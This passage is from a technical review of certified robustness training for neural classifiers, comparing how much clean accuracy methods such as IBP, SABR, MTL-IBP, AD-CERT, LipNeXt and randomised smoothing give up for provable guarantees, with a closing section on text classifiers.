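Clean accuracy also doesn't measure how well networks classify images with ordinary defects. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C, which are corrupted versions of the test sets. Adversarial and certified training generally helped networks keep their accuracy under blur, noise and pixelation, but made them more vulnerable than normally trained networks to changes in brightness and contrast, which shift every pixel far outside the perturbation set. The accuracy lost in practice therefore depends partly on which defects the images have.

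### Loss from attack resistance and loss from provability

Training a network to resist attacks lowers its clean accuracy, and making that resistance provable lowers it further. The table separates these two losses at the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network. It uses AD-CERT's teacher for this because the teacher has the same design as the network it teaches.

| Benchmark | Teacher's clean accuracy | Loss from normal training to teacher | Loss from teacher to AD-CERT | Accuracy under attack: teacher, AD-CERT |
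| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 0.03 | 0.22 | 98.97%, 98.55% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 0.07 | 0.58 | 93.83%, 94.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 2.60 | 9.46 | 72.41%, 68.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 17.72 | 19.86 | 41.99%, 36.69% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 1.18 | 6.72 | 33.16%, 31.14% |

At every radius except 8/255, switching from adversarial to certified training accounts for more than three quarters of the accuracy loss. On MNIST, adversarial training may not reduce clean accuracy at all. EDAC, a refined form of adversarial training that Mao and colleagues also tested, reached 99.58% clean accuracy at radius 0.1 and 99.51% at 0.3, slightly above the 99.50% from normal training.

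The almost even split at 8/255 depends on the choice of teacher. Melis and colleagues used a teacher with 73.55% clean accuracy for their main result, but one with 78.95% for their comparison of ways to learn from a teacher. Both are EDAC networks, but the first was trained for 30 epochs (passes through the training images) and the second for 240. They chose the shorter run because it gave slightly better students. They also tried two teachers trained with the standard projected gradient descent attack (PGD).

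| Teacher | Teacher: clean, under attack | AD-CERT student: clean, certified | Loss from normal training to teacher | Loss from teacher to student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 240 epochs | 78.71%, 35.93% | 53.17%, 35.21% | 12.56 | 25.54 |
| PGD, 30 epochs | 76.14%, 42.55% | 53.90%, 35.61% | 15.13 | 22.24 |
| EDAC, 240 epochs | 78.95%, 42.48% | 53.49%, 35.60% | 12.32 | 25.46 |
| EDAC, 30 epochs | 73.55%, 41.99% | 53.69%, 35.84% | 17.72 | 19.86 |

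The teachers' clean accuracies differ by 5.40 points, but their students' differ by only 0.73. A less accurate teacher therefore makes the accuracy loss from certified training look smaller, though the certified network's own accuracy changes little. The total loss stays between 37.4 and 38.1 points.

At this radius, the long EDAC run gives the fairest split of the accuracy loss between adversarial and certified training, because its network has higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under attack than the short run's. The short run's loss of 17.72 points is therefore more than this level of attack resistance requires. With the better teacher, adversarial training accounts for 12.32 points of the loss and certified training for another 25.46, about two thirds of the total.

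Both parts of this split are hard to interpret. The first part is too large if better adversarial training could achieve the same resistance with less loss of accuracy. The attacks might also miss many perturbations that cause errors. The teacher would then be less robust than it seems, and some of the loss in the second part would come from making the network robust.

Certified training did not make the networks more resistant to attack than their teachers, except slightly on MNIST at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the AD-CERT network with 53.69% clean accuracy is 25.02 points less accurate on clean images than the network from the long PGD run, but has almost the same accuracy under attack (36.69% against 35.93%).

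The difference comes from images that a network classifies correctly unless an attack alters them. These make up 42.78% of the test set for the PGD network and 17.00% for AD-CERT. At this radius, certified training mostly removes correct answers that an attack could have overturned. That is still a loss for someone who expects no attacks, because these answers are as useful to them as any others.

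### A search over whole Pareto fronts

Each of these figures comes from a single network. Mao and colleagues tuned theirs for certified accuracy and treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for the whole Pareto front of each method.

The study tested IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on CNN7. Each method has 12 to 14 settings to tune, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the radius used in training and the weights of the loss terms. A statistical model predicted clean and certified accuracy from the settings already tried, and the search program then picked the settings predicted to improve the front most. Three searches of 100 networks each gave 300 trials per method and benchmark.

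Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so during the search Kaulen and colleagues replaced certified accuracy with the share of images that fast, incomplete verifiers could prove robust. They ran the complete verifier only on networks from the resulting Pareto front, and where several had almost the same results, they picked one at random.

This substitute works better for some methods than for others. The incomplete and complete verifiers ranked the final IBP and CROWN-IBP networks at 8/255 in the same order by certified accuracy. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.33. The search may therefore have discarded MTL-IBP networks that would have done well with a complete verifier, so the method's true front could be better than the one found.

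Comparing single networks can give a false impression of how much clean accuracy they lose when the guarantee is stronger. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues published an MTL-IBP network with 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy. The CTBENCH version has 78.82% and 64.41%, which is 1.29 points less clean accuracy and 1.17 points more certified accuracy. Most of that loss in clean accuracy came from the choice of settings, since the search found an MTL-IBP network with 79.87% clean and 64.54% certified accuracy.

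They can also give a false ranking of methods. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP has much higher clean and certified accuracy than SABR in CTBENCH. After the search, MTL-IBP still has higher certified accuracy, but SABR has higher clean accuracy. The table compares CTBENCH networks with networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected from their fronts, again with clean accuracy first.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: CTBENCH → search | CIFAR-10, 8/255: CTBENCH → search | TinyImageNet, 1/255: CTBENCH → search |
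| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 67.49%, 55.99% → 69.18%, 55.99% | 48.51%, 35.28% → 50.98%, 35.35% | 26.77%, 19.82% → 32.12%, 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60%, 57.11% → 76.33%, 60.94% | 48.25%, 32.59% → 52.47%, 34.41% | 28.44%, 22.14% → 30.82%, 22.20% |
| SABR | 77.86%, 63.61% → 80.15%, 64.44% | 52.71%, 35.34% → 56.06%, 34.26% | 30.58%, 20.96% → 42.10%, 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82%, 64.41% → 79.87%, 64.54% | 54.28%, 35.41% → 54.18%, 35.27% | 35.97%, 27.73% → 39.75%, 30.67% |

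The largest change is for SABR on TinyImageNet, which gains 11.52 points of clean accuracy and 6.46 points of certified accuracy. Its loss of clean accuracy compared with normal training falls from 17.38 to 5.86 points. Another SABR network from the same front has 40.61% clean and 28.86% certified accuracy, so with better settings this 2022 method beats AD-CERT, a 2026 method, on both measures.

CROWN-IBP also improves greatly on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues describe the gain as nearly 6 points of clean accuracy over the best earlier results. Their selected networks have clean accuracy 5.26 points higher than the original CROWN-IBP publication, which used a different network design, and 8.73 points higher than CTBENCH. Certified accuracy also rises, by 5.89 and 3.83 points respectively.

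Different software does not explain these gains. When Kaulen and colleagues trained networks with their own software and the published settings at 2/255, clean accuracy was 67.35% for IBP and 80.04% for MTL-IBP, close to the published 66.84% and 80.11%.

Much of the improvement in the two older methods came from giving more weight to the clean loss. Gowal and colleagues started training with the clean loss and gradually moved away from it. Later work largely dropped this transition, but Kaulen and colleagues found it crucial for the best results. Mao and colleagues had similarly found that, at small radii, including some clean loss could raise both clean and certified accuracy by a large margin. Both findings fit the explanation that IBP over-regularises the network.

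Seemingly minor training settings also affect accuracy. In CTBENCH, changing only the penalty on large weights in IBP training at 2/255 produced clean accuracies from 65.41% to 67.81% and certified accuracies from 54.11% to 55.99%. On MNIST at 0.3, published IBP settings gave 93.18% certified accuracy in the CTBENCH software, and tuning raised it to 93.80%. After tuning, the advantage of TAPS and MTL-IBP over IBP was much smaller than earlier papers had claimed.

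### Tuning on the test images

The table somewhat overstates the performance of the searched networks because Kaulen and colleagues chose the networks' settings using the test images, as researchers in this field usually do. With settings chosen on held-out training images, the CIFAR-10 fronts were worse everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. This comparison may slightly overstate the effect of tuning on the test set, because a fifth of the training images were held out and, unless the final networks were retrained on the full set, they had less training data.

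A network can also be on a front by chance. Kaulen and colleagues trained each selected configuration with three random seeds and found that some no longer belonged on the front. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.5 points, so they treat only differences larger than 0.5 points as significant.

But luck cannot explain the largest gains. The standard error of an accuracy near 42% on 10,000 images is about 0.5 points. The highest score among 300 equally good networks would typically be a point or two above their average, far less than the 11.52 points that SABR gained on TinyImageNet.

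The size of the bias in the measured accuracy loss depends on how researchers tuned the baseline. Kaulen and colleagues searched only the settings of certified methods, while the normally trained network's accuracy of 91.27% comes from CTBENCH. A search of the same size for normal training would probably raise that figure too, which would increase the measured loss.

### Little progress at large radii

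At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR and MTL-IBP still clearly outperform IBP after the search. At 8/255, the combined front includes networks from all four methods, and the methods differ little. One IBP network from the search has 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy. AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 1.10 points higher and its certified accuracy 0.75 points higher, though its settings did not come from such a search.

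Differences of this size are close to the variation between training runs. Melis and colleagues trained three methods with three seeds each at this radius. Mean clean accuracy was practically the same for AD-CERT (53.76%), CC-DIST (53.73%) and MTL-IBP (53.54%). AD-CERT had the highest mean certified accuracy at 35.78%, compared with 34.68% for CC-DIST and 35.05% for MTL-IBP, but the standard deviation for MTL-IBP was 0.90 points. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled and that research should focus there.

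A better verifier would add little certified accuracy to current networks. The AD-CERT network at 8/255 has 36.69% accuracy under attack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points. Higher certified accuracy requires a more robust network. An adversarially trained CNN7 may already be more robust, since EDAC reaches 42.48% accuracy under attack.

Mao and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of the CTBENCH networks with their propagation tightness, τ, which measures how exact IBP's bounds are. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the methods with less tight bounds always had higher certified accuracy. At the larger radii there was no clear relation, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy. Training less strongly for tight bounds is therefore not a reliable way to improve a network at the larger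 radii.

IBP training tends to switch neurons off because a ReLU that stays off adds nothing to the width of the interval. On unchanged MNIST images, networks trained with MTL-IBP, TAPS or adversarial training kept more neurons active when trained for perturbations of 0.3 than for 0.1. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training again kept more neurons active at the larger perturbation, 8/255, but none of the certified methods did. A network that uses fewer neurons has less capacity for telling classes apart, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

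### What the results decide

The clearest result is that, at small radii, part of the older accuracy loss came from the training method and its settings, as the second view holds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, later networks of the same design beat IBP by wide margins on both clean and certified accuracy. The remaining loss on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 12.06 points for AD-CERT, or 9.31 points for a SABR network from the search with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy.

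Networks can be made verifiable with little loss of accuracy on MNIST, where AD-CERT loses less than a point, but so far not on CIFAR-10, even at the smaller radius. Mao and colleagues estimated that only 1.5% to 3.4% of the ReLUs in the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 are unstable, compared with about 1.0% to 1.3% for IBP. MTL-IBP has 11.33 points more clean accuracy with only a few more unstable ReLUs, which gives some reason to hope that further accuracy would not make verification impossible.

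The evidence on whether robustness itself requires a loss of accuracy depends on how reliable the attacks are. At 2/255, EDAC gives CNN7 89.18% clean accuracy and 72.42% accuracy under attack. If the true share of robust images is close to 72.42%, CNN7 can be more accurate and more robust than any certified version of it, and it needs to lose no more than 2.09 points of clean accuracy to be this robust. At 8/255, the corresponding limit is 12.32 points, for a network robust on 42.48% of images. If the attacks miss many errors, both limits could be far too low.

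Certified networks also tend to fail on the same images, which might mean that some images are impossible to classify robustly. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks on the 10,000 MNIST test digits at radius 0.3. All six lacked a proof for the same 452 digits. If the networks failed independently, there would be almost no such digits. But the six share a design and were all trained with interval bounds, so they may share weaknesses. EDAC does not use interval bounds, and its network failed on 498 digits under attack. If these are mostly the same digits, the images are the more likely cause.

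On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ReLU networks reach about 36% certified accuracy. SortNet, which has a different network design, reaches 40.39%, with 54.84% clean accuracy. In this setting, at least, the task therefore does not limit certified accuracy to 36%, and CNN7's limit must come from the training method, the network design or both.

The most direct way to find out how much clean accuracy a network must lose to be robust would be to run a complete verifier on an adversarially trained CNN7 until it finished, but current verifiers are probably too slow. A certified accuracy above 65.08% at 2/255 would prove that a network of this design can be robust on more images than AD-CERT while losing less clean accuracy. AD-CERT's additional loss would then come from training the network so that proofs finish in a reasonable time.

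A more practical experiment would use a task with a known solution. Researchers could take a certified CNN7, collect images on which a verifier proves that the network's answer never changes within the radius, and relabel the images with those answers. They would then train a new CNN7 from random weights on some of these images and test it on the others. The original network has 100% clean and 100% certified accuracy on this task.

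If the new network still lost many points, the cause would have to be the training method or a lack of examples, since neither overlapping classes nor the limits of the network design or verifier could explain the loss. The researchers could test whether examples were lacking by adding more images, which the original network can label without human help. If the loss remained however many images they added, it would come from the training method.

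A result near 100% would be harder to interpret, because the new task would probably be easier than the real one. The task would come from a network that certified training had found, and it would leave out the images that this network could not classify robustly. But at 8/255, such a result would still be evidence that certified training can find a good network when one exists, and it would make the task or the design of CNN7 a more likely cause of the loss.

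## Whether architecture, size or the kind of guarantee changes the loss

CNN7 is a small network, and most of the losses measured so far are for CNN7 with its robustness proved by interval bounds and branch and bound. A wider or deeper network might have more weight settings that are both accurate and easy to verify. A network whose design limits how fast its outputs change with its input needs no verifier, so it can be far larger.

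### Width and depth

Interval bounds get looser with depth much faster than with width. In their 2023 analysis of IBP training, Mao and colleagues calculated how much looser for networks with random weights and no activation functions. Suppose a pixel affects an output through d hidden neurons. Its true effect is a sum of d terms with random signs, which largely cancel, so the sum grows in proportion to √d. IBP adds up the sizes of the terms, and that total grows in proportion to d. For large d, the expected tightness is therefore

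τ ≈ 1.25/√d,

or 0.056 for d = 500. Making this layer four times as wide halves τ to 0.028. Adding two more layers of 500 neurons lowers it to at most 0.056², about 0.003. The errors multiply because later layers treat every point in the box they receive as reachable. Training has to remove this looseness, so a deeper network needs stronger regularisation.

Narrow layers can also widen the IBP limits. Suppose each image consists of thousands of numbers, but the images vary in only 100 independent directions. A layer with 100 neurons could compress them, and the next layer could restore them perfectly. If the directions were chosen at random, the IBP limits on the restored image would be about 64 times as wide as those on the original. Even the smallest box containing all the restored images would be about eight times as wide as the original limits. A layer with as many neurons as the image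 has numbers can avoid this widening by passing the image on unchanged.

Mao and colleagues tested this by doubling the width of CNN7. Each pair in the table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Benchmark and method | Standard width | Double width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, IBP | 67.93%, 55.85% | 68.06%, 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, IBP-R | 78.43%, 60.87% | 80.46%, 62.03% |
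| CIFAR-10, 2/255, SABR | 79.24%, 62.84% | 79.89%, 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, IBP | 47.35%, 34.17% | 47.83%, 33.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, SABR | 50.78%, 34.12% | 51.56%, 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, IBP | 25.33%, 19.46% | 25.40%, 19.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, SABR | 28.63%, 21.21% | 28.97%, 21.36% |

Clean accuracy rose in every row, by at most 2.03 points. That is much less than the 11.52 points SABR gained on TinyImageNet from better settings alone. Mao and colleagues write that certified accuracy improved in all settings, but their figures show a small fall for IBP at 8/255.

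Kaulen and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each architecture, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They compared CNN7 with a five-layer network, a nine-layer network, and versions of CNN7 with half and twice as many filters, the small pattern detectors that a convolutional layer slides across an image. The wide version did very well across the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, but it did not beat the others everywhere. More than half of the combined front for SABR consisted of standard CNN7 networks, mostly with high certified accuracy. The front for MTL-IBP also included three standard CNN7 networks and one five-layer network, and the front for CROWN-IBP included one five-layer network.

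Kaulen and colleagues call this experiment preliminary. They gave the verifier only 300 seconds per image, which may favour small networks, so a longer limit might increase the wide version's advantage. Still, neither experiment suggests that doubling the width would remove a loss of about twelve points.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

If a network has Lipschitz constant K, moving its input by a distance r moves its vector of scores by at most Kr. The distance is usually measured in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. All the guarantees so far have used the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value.

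Suppose K = 1 and the two highest scores are 2.1 and 1.5. The quickest way to close the gap is to lower one score and raise the other by the same amount, so an input change of length r can shrink the gap by at most √2·r. The answer therefore stays the same within

certified radius = gap / (√2·K) = 0.6 / 1.414 ≈ 0.42.

This calculation takes one run of the network and a division, however large the network is.

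A good value for K is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid limit, but it can be far too high because, as with interval bounds, calculating layer by layer misses how one layer can cancel another's effect. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is only a quarter of what it could be.

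Designers avoid this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used this approach to build certified image classifiers with up to two billion parameters.

In principle, a ReLU network restricted to K = 1 can give the same answers as any unrestricted ReLU network. Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, and dividing all its scores by that constant doesn't change its answers. The restriction only prevents large score gaps between nearby images, so training can't lower the loss just by making the weights larger.

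Orthogonal layers are much more restrictive in practice. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's borders preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can shift the image or reverse its sign, but it cannot average neighbouring pixels or detect an edge. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

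ReLU also loses the distances between negative numbers, because it turns them all into zero. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of some channels, which, combined with rotations, can sort two numbers a and b. A rotation turns them into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the second and rotating back gives the larger and the smaller number.

Transformers use attention to combine information from different positions. Attention has no simple Lipschitz bound, although *LipShiFT* (2025) presents a shift-based vision transformer that has one.

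### SortNet and AD-CERT

Lipschitz limits also work in the ℓ∞ norm. If no score can change by more than the largest pixel change, a gap of more than 2ε between the top two scores proves robustness at radius ε. SortNet limits its scores this way. Melis and colleagues compare its published results with those of AD-CERT, their interval-based method, with clean accuracy first in each pair.

| Benchmark | SortNet | AD-CERT |
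| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.01%, 98.14% | 99.25%, 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.46%, 93.40% | 98.85%, 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72%, 56.94% | 79.21%, 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84%, 40.39% | 53.69%, 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69%, 18.18% | 40.06%, 28.19% |

The better architecture on CIFAR-10 depends on the radius. At 8/255, SortNet's clean accuracy is 1.15 points higher and its certified accuracy is 4.55 points higher. At 2/255, they are 11.49 and 8.14 points lower, respectively. Its results at 2/255 are close to those of plain IBP in CTBENCH.

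SortNet's weakness at small radii may come partly from tuning as well as architecture. Its figures come from the original publication, whereas CTBENCH retuned the interval-based methods. Better settings improved SABR on TinyImageNet by about as much as SortNet trails AD-CERT in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues searched only interval-based methods, so it is unclear how much SortNet would gain from similar tuning. At 8/255, tuning both methods would preserve or widen SortNet's advantage unless AD-CERT gained more.

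### Larger networks and generated images

Most recent Lipschitz networks give guarantees in the ℓ2 norm. The table shows the best CIFAR-10 results of 2025 and 2026, from BRONet and LipNeXt, along with those of an older design, AOL. Hu and colleagues trained the LipNeXt networks and took the other figures from earlier work. Some of the networks also learned from images generated by a diffusion model.

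| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0%, 56.4%, 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6%, 57.2%, 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2%, 59.2%, 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2%, 58.8%, 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3%, 67.4%, 54.5% |
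| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2%, 68.0%, 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7%, 68.6%, 55.8% |

Without generated training images, making LipNeXt four times as large raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes robust on its training images without becoming equally robust on new ones. More images should reduce this problem, and the 256-million-parameter network did gain 3.2 points of clean accuracy and 11.6 points of certified accuracy at 108/255 with generated images.

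The extra images also seem to matter more than how a network keeps its matrices orthogonal or nearly orthogonal. Hu and colleagues list seven earlier designs, including BRONet, that all used generated images. The designs' clean accuracies range from 85.4% to 87.2%, and their certified accuracies at 108/255 range from 52.2% to 54.5%.

This suggests that a shortage of training examples causes part of the accuracy loss in certified networks. Kaulen et al. and Melis et al. trained their interval-based networks only on the standard training sets, so those networks might also benefit from generated images. But normally trained networks might improve too, and the accuracy loss would shrink only if certified networks improved more.

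The largest LipNeXt network has higher clean accuracy than the normally trained CNN7, which reaches 91.27%, but it is also much larger and was trained on more images, so the comparison does not show that its guarantee does not reduce accuracy. The increase from 88.2% to 92.7% when LipNeXt doubled in size needs an independent check, because the same increase in size added only 1.5 points on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes.

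ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, is a better test of scale. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a small and a large ℓ2 radius.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255: clean, certified | Radius 1: clean, certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3%, 37.6% | not given |
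| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | not given |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

At radius 36/255, BRONet with generated images has only 0.5 points less certified accuracy than the two-billion-parameter network, which is more than twenty times its size. The larger network has 4.7 points more clean accuracy.

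Hu and colleagues could train such large networks because they found a cheap way to keep the matrices orthogonal. An ordinary training step adds a small change to a matrix X, and the result is no longer orthogonal. They multiply X by the matrix exponential exp(A) instead, where A is a small matrix whose transpose is −A. The product stays orthogonal because

exp(A)ᵀ·exp(A) = exp(−A)·exp(A) = I,

where I is the identity matrix. For a very small A, the sum I + A + ½A² is close enough to the exponential and takes little computation. At the end of each pass through the data, the program replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove the accumulated error. One pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which is less than a tenth of its size.

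Hu and colleagues also varied width and depth separately on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1. With 32 layers, each doubling of the parameters through extra width added about 2.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points of certified accuracy. The widest of these networks, with a billion parameters, reached 51.7% clean and 30.0% certified accuracy, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Depth helped less, as going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width added 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of certified accuracy. If extra width kept adding accuracy at the same rate, raising certified accuracy from 30% to 50% would take about eleven more doublings, or some two thousand times as many parameters.

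### Guarantees in different norms

An ℓ2 radius and an ℓ∞ radius describe different sets of images. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a single pixel value to change by half its full range, while an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows every value to change, but each by only about 3%. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which is more than 0.5, so neither set contains the other.

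Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, measured whether training a network for certified robustness in one norm also gives it certified robustness in another. A CIFAR-10 network trained for the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 had only 6.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and a network trained for that ℓ2 radius had 0% at the ℓ∞ radius. Training for both norms together raised the share of images with both guarantees, which can never exceed the lower of the two separate certified accuracies.

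An ℓ2 guarantee implies an ℓ∞ guarantee at a smaller radius, so the two can still be compared to a limited extent. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by at most ε, the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most ε·√3072, or about 55ε. An ℓ2 guarantee at 108/255 therefore covers every ℓ∞ change up to 1.95/255, just under the usual small radius of 2/255. LipNeXt with 512 million parameters has this guarantee for 55.8% of test images, with a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Plain IBP certifies about the same share at 2/255, but its clean accuracy is 25 percentage points lower.

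AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy at 2/255 than LipNeXt but lower clean accuracy. LipNeXt used far more parameters and training images. The comparison still shows that a network can have both a substantial ℓ∞ guarantee and higher clean accuracy than a normally trained CNN7. The method does not extend well to 8/255, where it would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, more than four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table.

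### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee for a classifier of any design. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each pixel value of each copy, classifies all the copies and answers with the most common class. The noise has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the same class with probability p > ½, the majority answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

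σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

The formula follows from the worst possible classifier. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat", and an attacker moves the image a distance r in some direction. The attack lowers that share most if the classifier labels a copy "cat" exactly when the noise in that direction is below 1.28σ. The share then falls to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), which reaches one half at r = 1.28σ.

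Increasing the noise level σ enlarges the certified radius for a given vote share p. With σ = 1, a 74% vote share is enough to certify a radius of 0.64, whereas σ = 0.25 requires 99.5%. But more noise makes the images harder to classify. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of about 28, more than forty times the certified radius of 0.64.

A large σ can cause errors even if the underlying classifier is perfect. Suppose each input is a single number, labeled "dog" between −0.3 and 0.3 and "cat" elsewhere. At the input 0 with σ = 0.25, about 77% of the noisy copies stay in the "dog" range, so the majority vote is correct and the proved radius is 0.18. With σ = 0.5, only 45% stay there, so the majority vote is wrongly "cat". Smoothing therefore reduces clean accuracy wherever a class's region is small compared with the noise.

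Classifiers usually need training on noisy images to do well under smoothing. On ImageNet, large pretrained denoisers made this unnecessary. The denoiser cleans each noisy copy of the image, and an ordinary pretrained classifier labels the result. The formula still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a single classifier. Users can certify an accurate existing network this way without retraining it. A large σ still reduces clean accuracy because the denoiser recovers less of the original image.

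The guarantee is probabilistic because a program has to estimate p from a sample. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a certified radius of 0.75 for σ = 0.5. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises to 1.60. A large radius therefore requires many runs of the network for a single image, and even a prediction without a certificate needs a vote over many copies.

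Smoothing results are not comparable with the ℓ∞ results for CNN7. The smoothing guarantee is usually in the ℓ2 norm and has a small chance of being wrong. Smoothing also requires many runs of the network for each prediction, whereas an interval-based network takes a long time to verify but then needs only one run per prediction.

### Testing whether scale removes the loss

The ImageNet results give some evidence that larger networks lose less accuracy when trained to be robust. Raising the ℓ2 radius from 36/255 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 26.8 points for LiResNet, which has 51 million parameters, but by only 15.7 points for LipNeXt with one billion. The two networks also differ in design, so size may not explain the difference. Doubling LipNeXt to two billion parameters raised accuracy at both radii, but the drop between them was still 16.0 points.

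To test directly whether scale reduces the loss, researchers could train LipNeXt twice at each of several sizes, once with orthogonal matrices and once with unrestricted ones, on the same images. The difference in clean accuracy within each pair would be the loss due to the guarantee. If it shrank towards zero as the networks grew, while certified accuracy at a fixed radius stayed the same or rose, scale would be removing the loss. If both networks in each pair improved equally, larger certified networks would be more accurate, but the loss would stay the same. Researchers would also have to vary the number of training images separately from network size, since enlarging a network without adding images lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

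The same test at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would be even more informative, because CNN7 loses the most accuracy there. It would need a design with an ℓ∞ limit, such as SortNet, at sizes comparable to LipNeXt. At 2/255, Zhang and Sun estimated from overlapping classes that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. A higher result would show that their estimate was too low.

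## What text classifiers lose

Someone attacking a text classifier replaces, inserts or deletes whole words or characters, rather than shifting each value by a small amount such as 2/255 of its range, as in an image. The perturbation set is therefore a finite list of texts. If a sentence has 20 words and each has four possible substitutes, 80 versions differ from the original in one word and 3,040 differ in two. A program can run the network on all of these. If every word can change, there are 5²⁰ versions, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, which is too many to check one by one. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10³¹ versions and a maximum of 10²⁷¹ for film reviews in IMDB, a dataset that classifiers sort into positive and negative.

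A small change is also more likely to alter the correct label of a text than of an image. Changing one letter turns "now worth seeing" into "not worth seeing". Jia and colleagues avoid most such cases by allowing only similar words as substitutes. Other researchers allow any edits up to a maximum number. For short texts, the allowed edits must then include some that change the correct label. A robust classifier gives the original and the edited text the same label, so it must be wrong on one of them. Part of the accuracy loss is then unavoidable, for the same reason as in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

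### Boxes around word vectors

A network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. Jia and colleagues apply interval bound propagation by drawing the smallest box that contains the vectors of a word and all its substitutes, then carrying the box's limits through the network. The positions of the vectors determine how loose the limits are.

Suppose "good", "great" and "superb" have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The smallest box containing them runs from 0 to 2 in both coordinates, so it also contains (2, 0), which is not the vector for any of these words. If the network subtracts the second coordinate from the first, the result is 0 for all three words, but IBP gives a range from −2 to 2. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees turns them into (0, 0), (1.41, 0) and (2.83, 0). The box shrinks to a line segment, and IBP gives the correct value, 0.

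Jia and colleagues therefore pass fixed, pretrained word vectors through a trainable layer before they draw the box, so certified training can arrange the vectors to suit the box. The order matters because, in the example, rotating the box after drawing it would leave the range at −2 to 2.

The rest of the network adds more looseness, by an amount that depends on the architecture. A bag-of-words classifier averages the word vectors and ignores their order. Interval arithmetic computes the range of each coordinate of this average exactly, because every word has the same positive weight and can change independently. Only the few layers after the average add looseness. A convolutional network processes short windows of neighbouring words, and looseness grows with each layer.

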